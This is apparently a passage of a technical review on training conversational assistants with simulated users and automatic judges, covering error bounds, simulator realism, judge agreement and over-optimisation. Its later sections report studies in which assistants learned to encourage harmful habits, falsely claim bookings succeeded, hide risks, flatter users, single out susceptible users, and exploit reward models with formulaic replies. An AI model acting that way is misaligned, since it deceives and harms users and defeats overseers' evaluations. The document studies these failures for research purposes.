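DPO and REFUEL compare two replies to the same history, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so an error that affects all candidates equally cancels out. If a judge scores every conversation 0.15 too high, the estimated gap between the question and the draft is still 0.1, and three rollouts rank them correctly 66% of the time, as before.

Errors in the reward estimates are harmful when they depend on the reply. If only one of two candidates asks a question, a judge biased toward questions raises only that candidate's score. Wang and colleagues compared training on stored histories with training in live simulated conversations. In one of their examples, an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject it, but an overly agreeable simulated user accepts it and compliments the assistant. The same bias raises the score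 of a good edit much less, since a real user would have accepted that edit anyway.

A simulated user who gives away too much information can distort a comparison in the same way. If it mentions the scholarship right after any reply, the assistant can correct a nursing draft at once, so asking about the purpose gains nothing. Both conversations may then score well, even though asking was the better reply.

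*UserProxyBench* (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects reward by changing only that model and keeping the same GPT-5.5 agent. The agent's mean task reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, so at least one simulator's estimate must differ from the reward with real users by 0.076 or more. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar effect with GPT-4o as the agent, whose success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user.

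Some of this error would cancel in a comparison between two agents, but an average reward shows little about the error that would remain. In *UserProxyBench*, the agent's pass rate was 52 points lower in conversations where the simulated user departed from its goal. When the simulated user revealed information too early, the most common failure, the pass rate was only 4 points lower on average. On telecom tasks, the agent earned the same reward, 0.947, with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated user, but the two models scored 0.474 and 0.737, respectively, on the benchmark's separate measure of the user's behaviour.

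Scorers can also pass conversations that went wrong. *ARGUS* (2026) examined simulated shopping and booking conversations in which an automatic check tested only the final result, such as whether the right order existed. Some simulated users reached that result by a shortcut that broke their instructions, and the check passed those conversations. The check's false-positive rate was 64.7% in the worst combination of simulator and model.

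The two kinds of error can occur together. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators cooperate more than people do and often rate the agent more favourably. Generous ratings don't distort a comparison if they raise every candidate's score equally, but excessive cooperation helps a candidate most when a real user would have objected.

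### How simulator errors can build up over a conversation

A wrong message from the simulated user also changes the rest of the conversation. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting simulation gap. They consider a conversation of H turns, each with a reward between −R and R, where J is the expected total reward.

The error at turn t, δ_t, compares the simulated user with the real one on the histories that the assistant reaches with real users. For each history and reply, one takes the probability that each user would send each possible next message, adds up the absolute differences, and averages the result over the histories. The result is 0 if the two users behave identically and 2 if they never send the same message. A δ of 0.1 means that the simulator places 5% of its probability on the wrong messages. The bound is

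|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · ( H·δ_1 + (H−1)·δ_2 + … + 1·δ_H )

To derive it, let D_t be the same kind of difference between the real and simulated distributions of whole histories after turn t. Both kinds of conversation begin in the same way, so D_0 = 0. The proof then introduces a hybrid case in which the simulator responds to histories from real conversations:

1. The real and hybrid cases differ only in who writes the latest message, so the difference between them is δ_t.
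2. The hybrid and simulated cases have the same assistant and the same simulator, but start from histories that already differ by D_{t−1}. Applying the same random process to both cannot increase that difference.
3. Together these give D_t ≤ D_{t−1} + δ_t, and therefore D_t ≤ δ_1 + … + δ_t.
4. The expected reward at turn t, counted after the user has responded, can differ by at most R · D_t. Adding up the turns counts δ_1 in all H of them, δ_2 in H − 1, and so on.

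With δ = 0.1 at every turn and R = 1, the bound for five turns is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5. For ten turns it is 5.5. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the turns from five to ten more than triples it.

The bound for history mismatch has the same form. Here the user stays the same and the assistants differ. Let π be the trained assistant and π_log the one that produced the logs, and let ε_t be the average difference between their reply probabilities on the logged histories at turn t. Then

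|J(π) − J(π_log)| ≤ R · ( H·ε_1 + (H−1)·ε_2 + … + 1·ε_H )

The derivation follows the same steps, with the assistant's replies in place of the user's messages. A different reply at turn t changes the history for all later turns, so the difference between the histories grows by at most ε_t per turn.

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors in training on stored histories "compound quadratically". This overstates their result, which is an upper bound and shows only that the effect can't grow faster than quadratically. The bound also applies to changes for better or worse. An assistant that replies differently from the logged one may do better, which is usually the purpose of training, so a large ε is not in itself an error.

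The quadratic growth also depends on rewarding every turn. If only the finished conversation receives a score, steps 1 to 3 still apply, but step 4 counts just one reward, and the bound becomes

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · ( δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_H )

With the same numbers, this is 0.5 for five turns and 1.0 for ten, so it grows linearly with the number of turns. If scores run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, both figures halve, because subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves differences unchanged and puts every score between −0.5 and 0.5. The linear version applies to *CollabLLM*'s conversation-level reward and to Wang and colleagues' own training, which scores only the final document or answer.

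A real gap would reach these worst-case bounds only if each wrong message distorted the reward estimate as much as possible and later errors never offset earlier ones. A difference in probabilities can also be harmless. A simulator that writes "thanks" where people write "thank you" has a large δ at that turn, but the difference may not affect the reward.

No one knows δ for a real population of users either, because each person sends only one of the many messages they might have sent. Wang and colleagues did not measure it, and the simulator they call calibrated was trained on conversations in which a larger model played the user.

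Tuning depends on the difference between the estimated rewards of two replies. The linear bound applies to each estimate separately, so if one is too high and the other too low, the difference can be off by as much as twice the bound. If the two errors are equal, they cancel.

### How many turns to simulate

The linear bound is a reason to keep rollouts short, because each extra turn gives the simulated conversation another chance to depart from what real users would do. But a short rollout may end before a good reply has paid off. In this invented example, a positive gap means that the question scores better than the draft, and the simulator shifts the gap by 0.03 per turn in favour of the draft:

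| Simulated turns | Gap with real users by then | Simulator's shift | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Only rollouts of two or three turns rank the question first. In shorter rollouts, the assistant has not yet used the user's answer. In longer ones, the accumulated simulator error outweighs the true advantage, and by the fifth turn the bias is 0.15, as in the ranking example. Detecting estimated gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 would also take a great many rollouts.

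The best evidence on this trade-off with real users comes from Meta, where Li, Nath and colleagues (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026) tested whether simulated conversations could predict the results of A/B tests between versions of an assistant. Each version answered a selected message from a real conversation and then continued with a simulated user. A classifier scored every reply by how likely the user was to return within six hours, and the researchers averaged these scores over the turns.

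They compared the predictions with users' actual engagement over seven days, in 130 comparisons from six experiments. The table gives the F1 score of the predictions:

| Simulated turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 68.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 81.9 | 81.2 | 76.2 |

Most of the gain came from the first simulated turn, and eight turns did worse than one. At three turns, scoring only the final reply did slightly better than averaging over the replies, with an F1 of 83.5, but at eight turns its F1 fell to 57.5. Averaging is safer in long rollouts because it includes the early replies, which are closest to the real conversation.

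For a fixed number of classifier scores, simulating more turns also worked better than adding conversations. With 1,000 scores, Li and colleagues reached an F1 of 79.8 by continuing 250 conversations for three turns, compared with 68.2 by scoring the first reply in 1,000 conversations.

These results are exploratory because the researchers chose the best settings using the same data they report. In a broader set of 218 comparisons, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with an uncertainty range from −6.7 to 23.7. Longer rollouts also lost more conversations to a length limit, which may account for part of the decline at eight turns. Tuning compares single replies, whose effects are usually smaller than those of the whole assistant versions compared in the study. Engagement also differs from usefulness, since a user may come back because the first answer failed.

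Long rollouts can give worse results even when the simulator is not the cause. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for emotional support. Their simulator records the user's emotional and cognitive state. For each candidate reply, they restored the state at that point, simulated the next one, two or three turns, and rewarded the improvement in the state. Two turns worked best. When they instead rewarded only the change from one turn to the next, the average improvement score fell from 79.1 to 75.4.

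The same simulator provided the training rewards and these test scores, so its differences from real people can't explain why three turns did worse than two. Bo and colleagues attribute the decline to noise. A state measured three turns later also depends on the assistant's later replies, which vary between rollouts. More rollouts would reduce this noise but require more compute, so the best number of turns depends partly on how much compute is available.

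### Why a trained simulator becomes less reliable as the assistant changes

The error δ_t is an average over the histories that arise with the current assistant, so it can grow during training even though the simulator stays the same. Suppose that assistants in the logs asked a clarifying question in 5% of conversations. The simulator's training data then contains few answers to such questions, and its error is 0.6 after a clarifying question but only 0.05 after other replies. Its average error with an assistant like those in the logs is 0.08. If training raises the share of clarifying questions to 80%, the average error rises to 0.49.

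This problem affects any simulator that learns from logs, because imitation training reduces errors only on the histories in the data. Suh and colleagues trained one simulator on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, all of them with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They trained a second on later conversations with other assistants and kept it for testing, to check whether the tuned assistants could also handle a different set of users.

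*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of error in simulators that follow a description of the user. Developers often have a model write this description after reading a whole logged conversation, and then train the simulator to act on it. But a user described as "easily frustrated" may have been frustrated because the logged assistant was unhelpful. The simulated user will then get annoyed with a helpful assistant too.

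In one numerical example, a shopping assistant can recommend either of two items. Real users buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The logged assistant recommended each equally often, so half of all users bought something and were labelled as buyers. The simulator draws its users in the same proportions, and those labelled as buyers buy whichever item the assistant recommends. An assistant that always recommends the good item would therefore sell to 80% of real users but only 50% of simulated ones.

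By the same reasoning, an assistant that always recommended the bad item would also sell to 50% of the simulated users. The reward estimates for the two recommendations would be equal, so training would not favor the good one. The simulator in *DIAL* could have this problem, because its prompt includes a summary of the real session it re-enacts. A general statement of intent, such as the ones UserLM uses, contains less information about how the conversation went.

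Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that the mismatch grows with the length of the conversation. They use the ratio between the probability of the user's messages under real behaviour and their probability under the simulator. If a change of assistant adds a variance of at least η to this ratio at each turn, then after T turns the ratio's variance is at least (1 + η)^T − 1, which grows exponentially.

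The experiment used conversations between people and shopping assistants with different styles. The simulators were trained on conversations with nine of the assistants and then talked to imitations of four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn, but the standard simulator wrote 25.4. The simulator also expressed negative feelings in 26.8% of cases, compared with 11.9% for real users.

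The researchers tested two remedies. One replaces the fixed description with a record of the user's state, such as mood and current aim, which the simulator updates at each turn from the conversation so far. The other gives the simulator the assistant's instructions. The table shows how much the total number of words from simulated users varied, relative to real users, where 1 is a perfect match:

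| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed description | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| Fixed description and assistant's instructions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State updated at each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Updated state and assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Both remedies clearly helped, although word counts are only a rough measure of how realistic a simulated user is. Updating the state helped more, and it also suits tuning better. The four new assistants differed from the others in their instructions, whereas tuning changes a model's weights and may leave its instructions untouched. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest using a short summary of an assistant's observed behaviour when its instructions are hidden, and developers could rewrite such a summary as training proceeds. The simulator's input would then include the fact that the assistant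 now asks what a statement is for, but the simulator would still have few real answers to that question to learn from.

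## How well do simulated users and automatic judges agree with real people?

A simulated user can match real ones in three respects: its messages may sound like a person's, ratings from its conversations may rank assistants as real users would, and its rollouts may correctly show which of two replies by the same assistant works out better. Tuning depends on the third, because it compares a model's draft with its own clarifying question, but researchers have mostly measured the first two.

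### Ratings of whole assistants

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and nine language models for *SimulatorArena*. In 450, the model tutored someone through a maths problem, and in 459 it helped someone write a document. The 107 participants chose a problem or topic that interested them, talked for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then took the participant's place in a new conversation with the same assistant on the same task, and also rated the result.

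The simulated student wrote about 90 words per message when its prompt contained only the task and some background, while people wrote 16. The researchers therefore added a profile of the individual participant, which GPT-4o had written from that person's real conversation. A profile could cover the person's knowledge, preferences, writing habits and ways of interacting, such as how often they asked for clarification. The best profile for maths described only ways of interacting and reduced the average to 24 words.

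The table gives Spearman correlations between the two sets of ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each of the 27 groups pairs one assistant with one of three difficulty levels or document types.

| Ratings compared | Maths: no profile | Maths: best profile | Documents: no profile | Documents: best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
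| Averages of 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Averages of nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues argue for simulated users using the correlation in the middle row and the difference in cost. A simulated maths conversation cost $0.09, while a human one cost $5.33. But the groups differ in task as well as in assistant, so part of that correlation could come simply from lower ratings on harder problems.

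For documents, simulated users' ranking of the nine assistants barely matched real people's. This is partly because seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, which left little order to recover. Simulated users also rated the two weak assistants clearly lower, which is why the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which gives weight to large gaps, was 0.93. So the simulator can tell a poor writing assistant from a decent one, but there is no good evidence that it can rank the decent ones.

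The top row is closer to what tuning needs. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation ρ implies that they agree on which of two randomly chosen conversations was better with probability

P(same order) = ½ + (1/π) · arcsin( 2 · sin(πρ/6) )

For ρ = 0.36 this is 62%, and for ρ = 0.77 it is 79%. Human ratings are also noisy. When two people used the same assistant for the same document topic, their ratings of the interaction differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. With this much disagreement between people, no simulator could predict single ratings very well.

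The profiles may also make the simulator look better than it is. They come from finished conversations, so they may reflect how well the assistant did, which is the problem Tennenholtz and colleagues identified.

Dou and colleagues also found that the profiles with the most realistic messages did not always give the ratings closest to people's.

### Simulated customers are easier to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou and colleagues, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. The 451 participants played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, with three people per task. The same GPT-5.2 agent served them and 31 simulators. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share, up to 77.8%, when most of the general-purpose models simulated the customer.

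The researchers counted certain features in the customers' messages:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also gave more detail than people did. UserLM-8b, although trained on real users' messages, averaged 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

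One pair of conversations shows why this makes the agent's job easier. The agent had trouble finding the reservation the customer wanted to change. The human participant bluntly rejected the wrong one and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right trip, and meanwhile told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. A reward estimate from the simulated conversation would hardly reflect the agent's mistake.

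The counts come from word lists applied to all messages, so they don't show how people react to a particular error. The participants were also role-playing. Someone who has really lost a refund is probably angrier than someone paid to ask for one, so the true gap in frustration is likely wider than the measured one.

Asking for more realistic behaviour in the prompt did not fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share of uncertain ones rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Signs of emotion became rarer. The researchers' overall score for similarity to people, which runs from 0 to 100, dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

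Because people talked to only one agent, the study cannot show whether simulators rank agents as people do. *Lost in Simulation* also used only one agent, GPT-4o, but it compares results task by task. The researchers chose 18 shopping tasks spread evenly over six levels of success with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and participants in the United States came close to it, at 45.2%. The differences were much larger at individual levels: people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate was 60%.

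Some of that difference is an artefact of the small number of simulated runs. Each level contains three tasks with five runs apiece, and a task that fails all five would sometimes succeed in a sixth. But the small number of runs can't explain the differences between groups of people who did the same tasks. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. The average gap between real and simulated results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

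The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with real users, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. An assistant tuned with such a simulator gets less practice at recovering when a user has misunderstood something.

### Kinds of user that simulators miss

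A simulator can be right on average and still leave out whole groups of users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 simulators for such omissions. The researchers took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the real users' goals. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

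If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the measure of missing behaviour is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over clusters of P(c) · log[ P(c) / Q(c) ]

This grows when real users often do something that the simulator rarely does. Swapping P and Q gives the opposite measure, which grows when the simulator does things that real users don't. A combined score covers both, with 0 for identical behaviour:

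| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |

These scores are higher than the paper's formula allows for the KL values printed beside them, so it is safer to treat them as a ranking than as distances. UserLM-8b also had an advantage because its training data overlaps with the test conversations.

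In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for another, but it missed terse, commanding users and added greetings, thanks and farewells that real users rarely write. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding score to 0.226, a small improvement compared with the gap to 0.028.

The gap is probably somewhat overstated. The real users talked to the older assistants in WildChat, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People may well be curter with a weaker assistant.

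### Following the goal and sounding human

Prompted models and trained simulators tend to fail in opposite ways. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 simulators on 2,000 goals from WildChat, each containing one to seven pieces of information to convey. A conversation counted as valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of this information, ended the conversation, passed as human with at least one of three automatic detectors, and avoided basic faults such as copying out the goal.

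| User | Information conveyed | Passed as human | Ended the conversation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 49.8% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 37.5% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, imitation only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% (by definition) | 80.2% |

The researchers built their own simulator, UserLM-2.0. They first trained it by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the information, fooling a detector, and stopping only once it had said everything. As in DIAL, they kept retraining the detector. They also gave the simulator a vaguer version of the goal than the one they checked it against, so that it would get little reward for reciting the goal.

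Gul and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the simulator follow its goal better without making it less natural, but their three detectors gave mixed results. After reinforcement learning, the average probability that the simulator's conversations were real fell from 25% to 9% according to a detector trained to recognise this simulator, and from 51% to 36% according to one trained on many simulators. Only Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, rated the messages as more human than before, and a pass requires only one of the three detectors.

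The order in which users reveal information matters most for clarifying questions. Real users gave 56% of the information in their first message, while two prompted models gave 70% to 77%, leaving the assistant less to ask about. Longer goals were harder to simulate. When a goal had seven pieces of information, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of the real ones.

A simulator's ranking depends heavily on the test. HumanLM-opinion, which its developers trained to match users' goals, opinions and emotions, scored 0.247 in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison, level with the best models. On τ-bench it scored 46.9 on an index of similarity to people, against 76.0 for the best simulator. In Gul and colleagues' test, only 0.2% of its conversations were valid, the lowest share among the 12 simulators.

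Simulators can sound like real users without reacting like them. In one experiment in *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), simulators replaced the real users partway through 150 conversations. Showing the simulators examples of real users' messages brought their wording closer to the actual user's for 11 of 12 models. But on each of three measures of how well they matched the user's feedback, such as a dislike, the examples helped only three of ten models.

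### How far judges agree with people

Dou and colleagues' data let us separate the judge's errors from the simulator's. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents, over the same 27 groups. With the best simulated users, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. Much of the disagreement over documents therefore came from the simulated conversations, not the judge.

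Automatic judges agree with people most when the question has a checkable answer. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, six judge models checked replies against specific written requirements and agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. For whole conversations with tool-using agents, *ToolTurns* (2026) reports agreement of 0.68 on whether the task succeeded and 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality. Its quality scores also ranked the agents very differently from task completion (correlation 0.23), so a judge's rating of the conversation is a poor substitute for checking whether the user's task was completed.

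Kappa can be misleading when nearly every conversation is good. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge with people on 30 emotional-support dialogues from each of two systems. Kappa was lower for the second system than for the first (0.19 against 0.57), even though the judge gave exactly the human rating more often (87% of cases against 70%). People had rated almost all of the second system's dialogues highly, and such a narrow range of ratings can lower kappa even when agreement is high. The same problem arises as tuning improves an assistant, because its candidate replies become harder to tell apart.

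Agreement may also depend on whether the human rater took part in the conversation. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), three researchers rated dialogues they had read, and GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs most closely on empathy and respectful tone. Zhou and colleagues instead collected ratings from people who had just interacted with the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than these users did on a three-point scale, and overestimated their willingness to use it again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than they did.

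Automatic checks also disagreed with the participants. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check successful, and a third of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants can be wrong, since a customer who hears that the refund has gone through may not notice that it went to the wrong card. The check can also be wrong, because some of the benchmark's tasks have known errors.

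### Which of two replies the user prefers

Hong and colleagues come closest to making the comparison that tuning requires. They collected 800 pairs of replies from the logs of a widely used Chinese assistant. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, and the user had either chosen between them or asked for a new reply. Judges then predicted the preferred reply, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

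| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| 18 prompted language models | 55–65% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on regenerated replies | 59.5% |
| Reward model that compares both replies directly, same training data | 76.9% |
| Human annotators | 82.7% |

The prompted models did worst on pairs where the preferred reply was the one that suited the user's style, averaging 53.6% against the annotators' 80.7%. Adding a short profile of the user, with details such as age group and education, raised the best reward model's overall score from 76.9% to 81.9%, mostly through better results on style. By contrast, GPT-5.5 fell from 63.8% to 58.6% when it reasoned more before giving its verdict.

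The best reward model had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same platform. That data is also labeled on the assumption that a regenerated reply is better than the first one, although people sometimes regenerate a reply just to see what else comes up.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show which reply to reinforce. The judges predicted an immediate choice between two replies, so the test, like standard preference-based fine-tuning, leaves out later turns.

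A direct test would give the draft to some real users and the question to others, let both groups continue their conversations, and check whether the reply with the better average outcome also scores higher in simulated rollouts. None of these studies includes such a test. The Meta experiments by Li and colleagues compare simulated conversations with real outcomes, but only for whole versions of an assistant.

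Such a test would need many people. If the question leads to conversations that score 0.1 higher on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier ranking example, an experiment would need about 140 users for each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few users arrive with exactly the same history, so researchers would have to pool similar requests, and the better reply may not be the same for all of them.

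## What does a model learn when it is tuned against a faulty estimate?

Tuning makes the highest-scoring replies more common. A reply can score highly because it is good, or because the simulated user or the judge overrates it. An error that affects only a few of the assistant's replies before tuning can therefore affect most of its replies by the end.

### How a search for good replies finds overrated ones

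Suppose, in an invented example, that 99 of every 100 replies an assistant might give are ordinary. Their true values follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their reward estimates are exactly right. The remaining reply leads to poor conversations, worth 0.2, but has an estimate of 1.0. A developer samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest estimate:

| Replies sampled | Chance that an overrated one is among them | Average estimate of the reply kept | Its average true value |
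|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The estimate keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls. Checking the estimates on the untuned assistant's replies would give little warning, because those estimates are only 0.008 too high on average. Repeated DPO or GRPO updates have an effect similar to picking one reply out of 500. Each update makes the overrated reply a little more likely, so it turns up more often in the next batch and training reinforces it again.

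The simulated user and the scorer determine which replies are overrated. Wang and colleagues describe an agreeable simulated user that praises a badly flawed edit. If the judge treats this praise as a sign of success, the assistant can learn to present any edit with confidence, because getting the edit right earns nothing extra. Comparing the finished document with a reference removes this incentive, because a bad edit scores badly even if the user praises it.

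That comparison does not help when the simulated user gives away the answer. Wang and colleagues' simulator has the reference solution in its prompt, as *CollabLLM*'s does. An assistant tutoring a maths student could learn to ask "What do you think the answer is?" and repeat the response. The final answer would be correct and pass the check, but a real student wouldn't have known it.

Wang and colleagues present the flawed edit as an illustration, not a transcript. The assistant they trained with a simulator that was only prompted did get worse at editing documents, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

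### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such replies when they were harmful. They built simulated users whose approval an assistant could win by harmful means:

| Conversation | What led to high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
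| Talking about a harmful habit with a therapy chatbot | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking with a tool that always fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

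Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and conversations lasted one or two turns. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would, except in the risky-advice task, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

The assistant was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In each round they marked the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, updated the model, and collected new conversations with it.

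The assistant had already been through safety training and at first showed almost none of these harmful behaviours, apart from some bad advice in the risky-advice task. The behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and they also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the results don't measure how often real users reward it. But ordinary random sampling from a safety-trained model was enough to find the harmful replies.

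In the therapy conversations, the researchers then had only some of the users reward harm. Even when just 2% did, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved properly with the rest. It could distinguish them because the notes on each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The assistant could also learn to identify susceptible users from an arbitrary clue. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The assistant learned to use that difference. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to judge from the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. An average over all users can hide this kind of behaviour, since an assistant that harms 2% of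 them may look fine overall.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety-training data, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to identify and discard harmful conversations before training. It often reduced harm, but none of the four versions tested was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

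Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change after the harmful training. Mixing in safety data improved these scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

These are early results with small models and very short conversations. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the problem worse, but their experiments don't test this.

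### Scores that rise while quality falls

The pattern in the invented example is called over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first measured it systematically for language models in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then tuned language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores kept rising as the tuned model moved away from its starting point, but the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score after reinforcement learning followed

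gain = d · ( a − b · ln d )

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that it produced the same rise and fall in quality. Quality sometimes began to drop before the end of the first pass through the data.

More recently, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to hold conversations as a counsellor. The reward came from a Bradley–Terry model of clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another scores the conversation.

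The assistant was first trained on single replies to stored conversations. Its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. Other habits included asking several questions at once and ending with a choice between two options. None of these is a serious fault in a single reply, but together they made the assistant formulaic.

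To try to fix this, Baldo and colleagues trained the assistant over several turns, so that the reward model would see the repetition in the conversation history. They started from stored conversations and had DeepSeek 4.1 Flash play the patient while the assistant wrote up to four replies. The reward was the average of the reward model's scores for those replies. As the reward increased, MindEval scores again rose and then fell.

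Some of the habits also appeared in single-reply training, which had no simulated patient. The same flawed reward model scored the replies in both cases, though the extra turns gave it more replies to score. This suggests that the assistant was mainly exploiting the reward model, not the simulator.

### Rating advice after its consequences

An assistant that falsely claims to have booked a flight gets a good rating because the conversation ends before the user discovers there is no booking. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with hindsight simulation. A model simulates what the user decides and how the decision turns out, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing the outcome.

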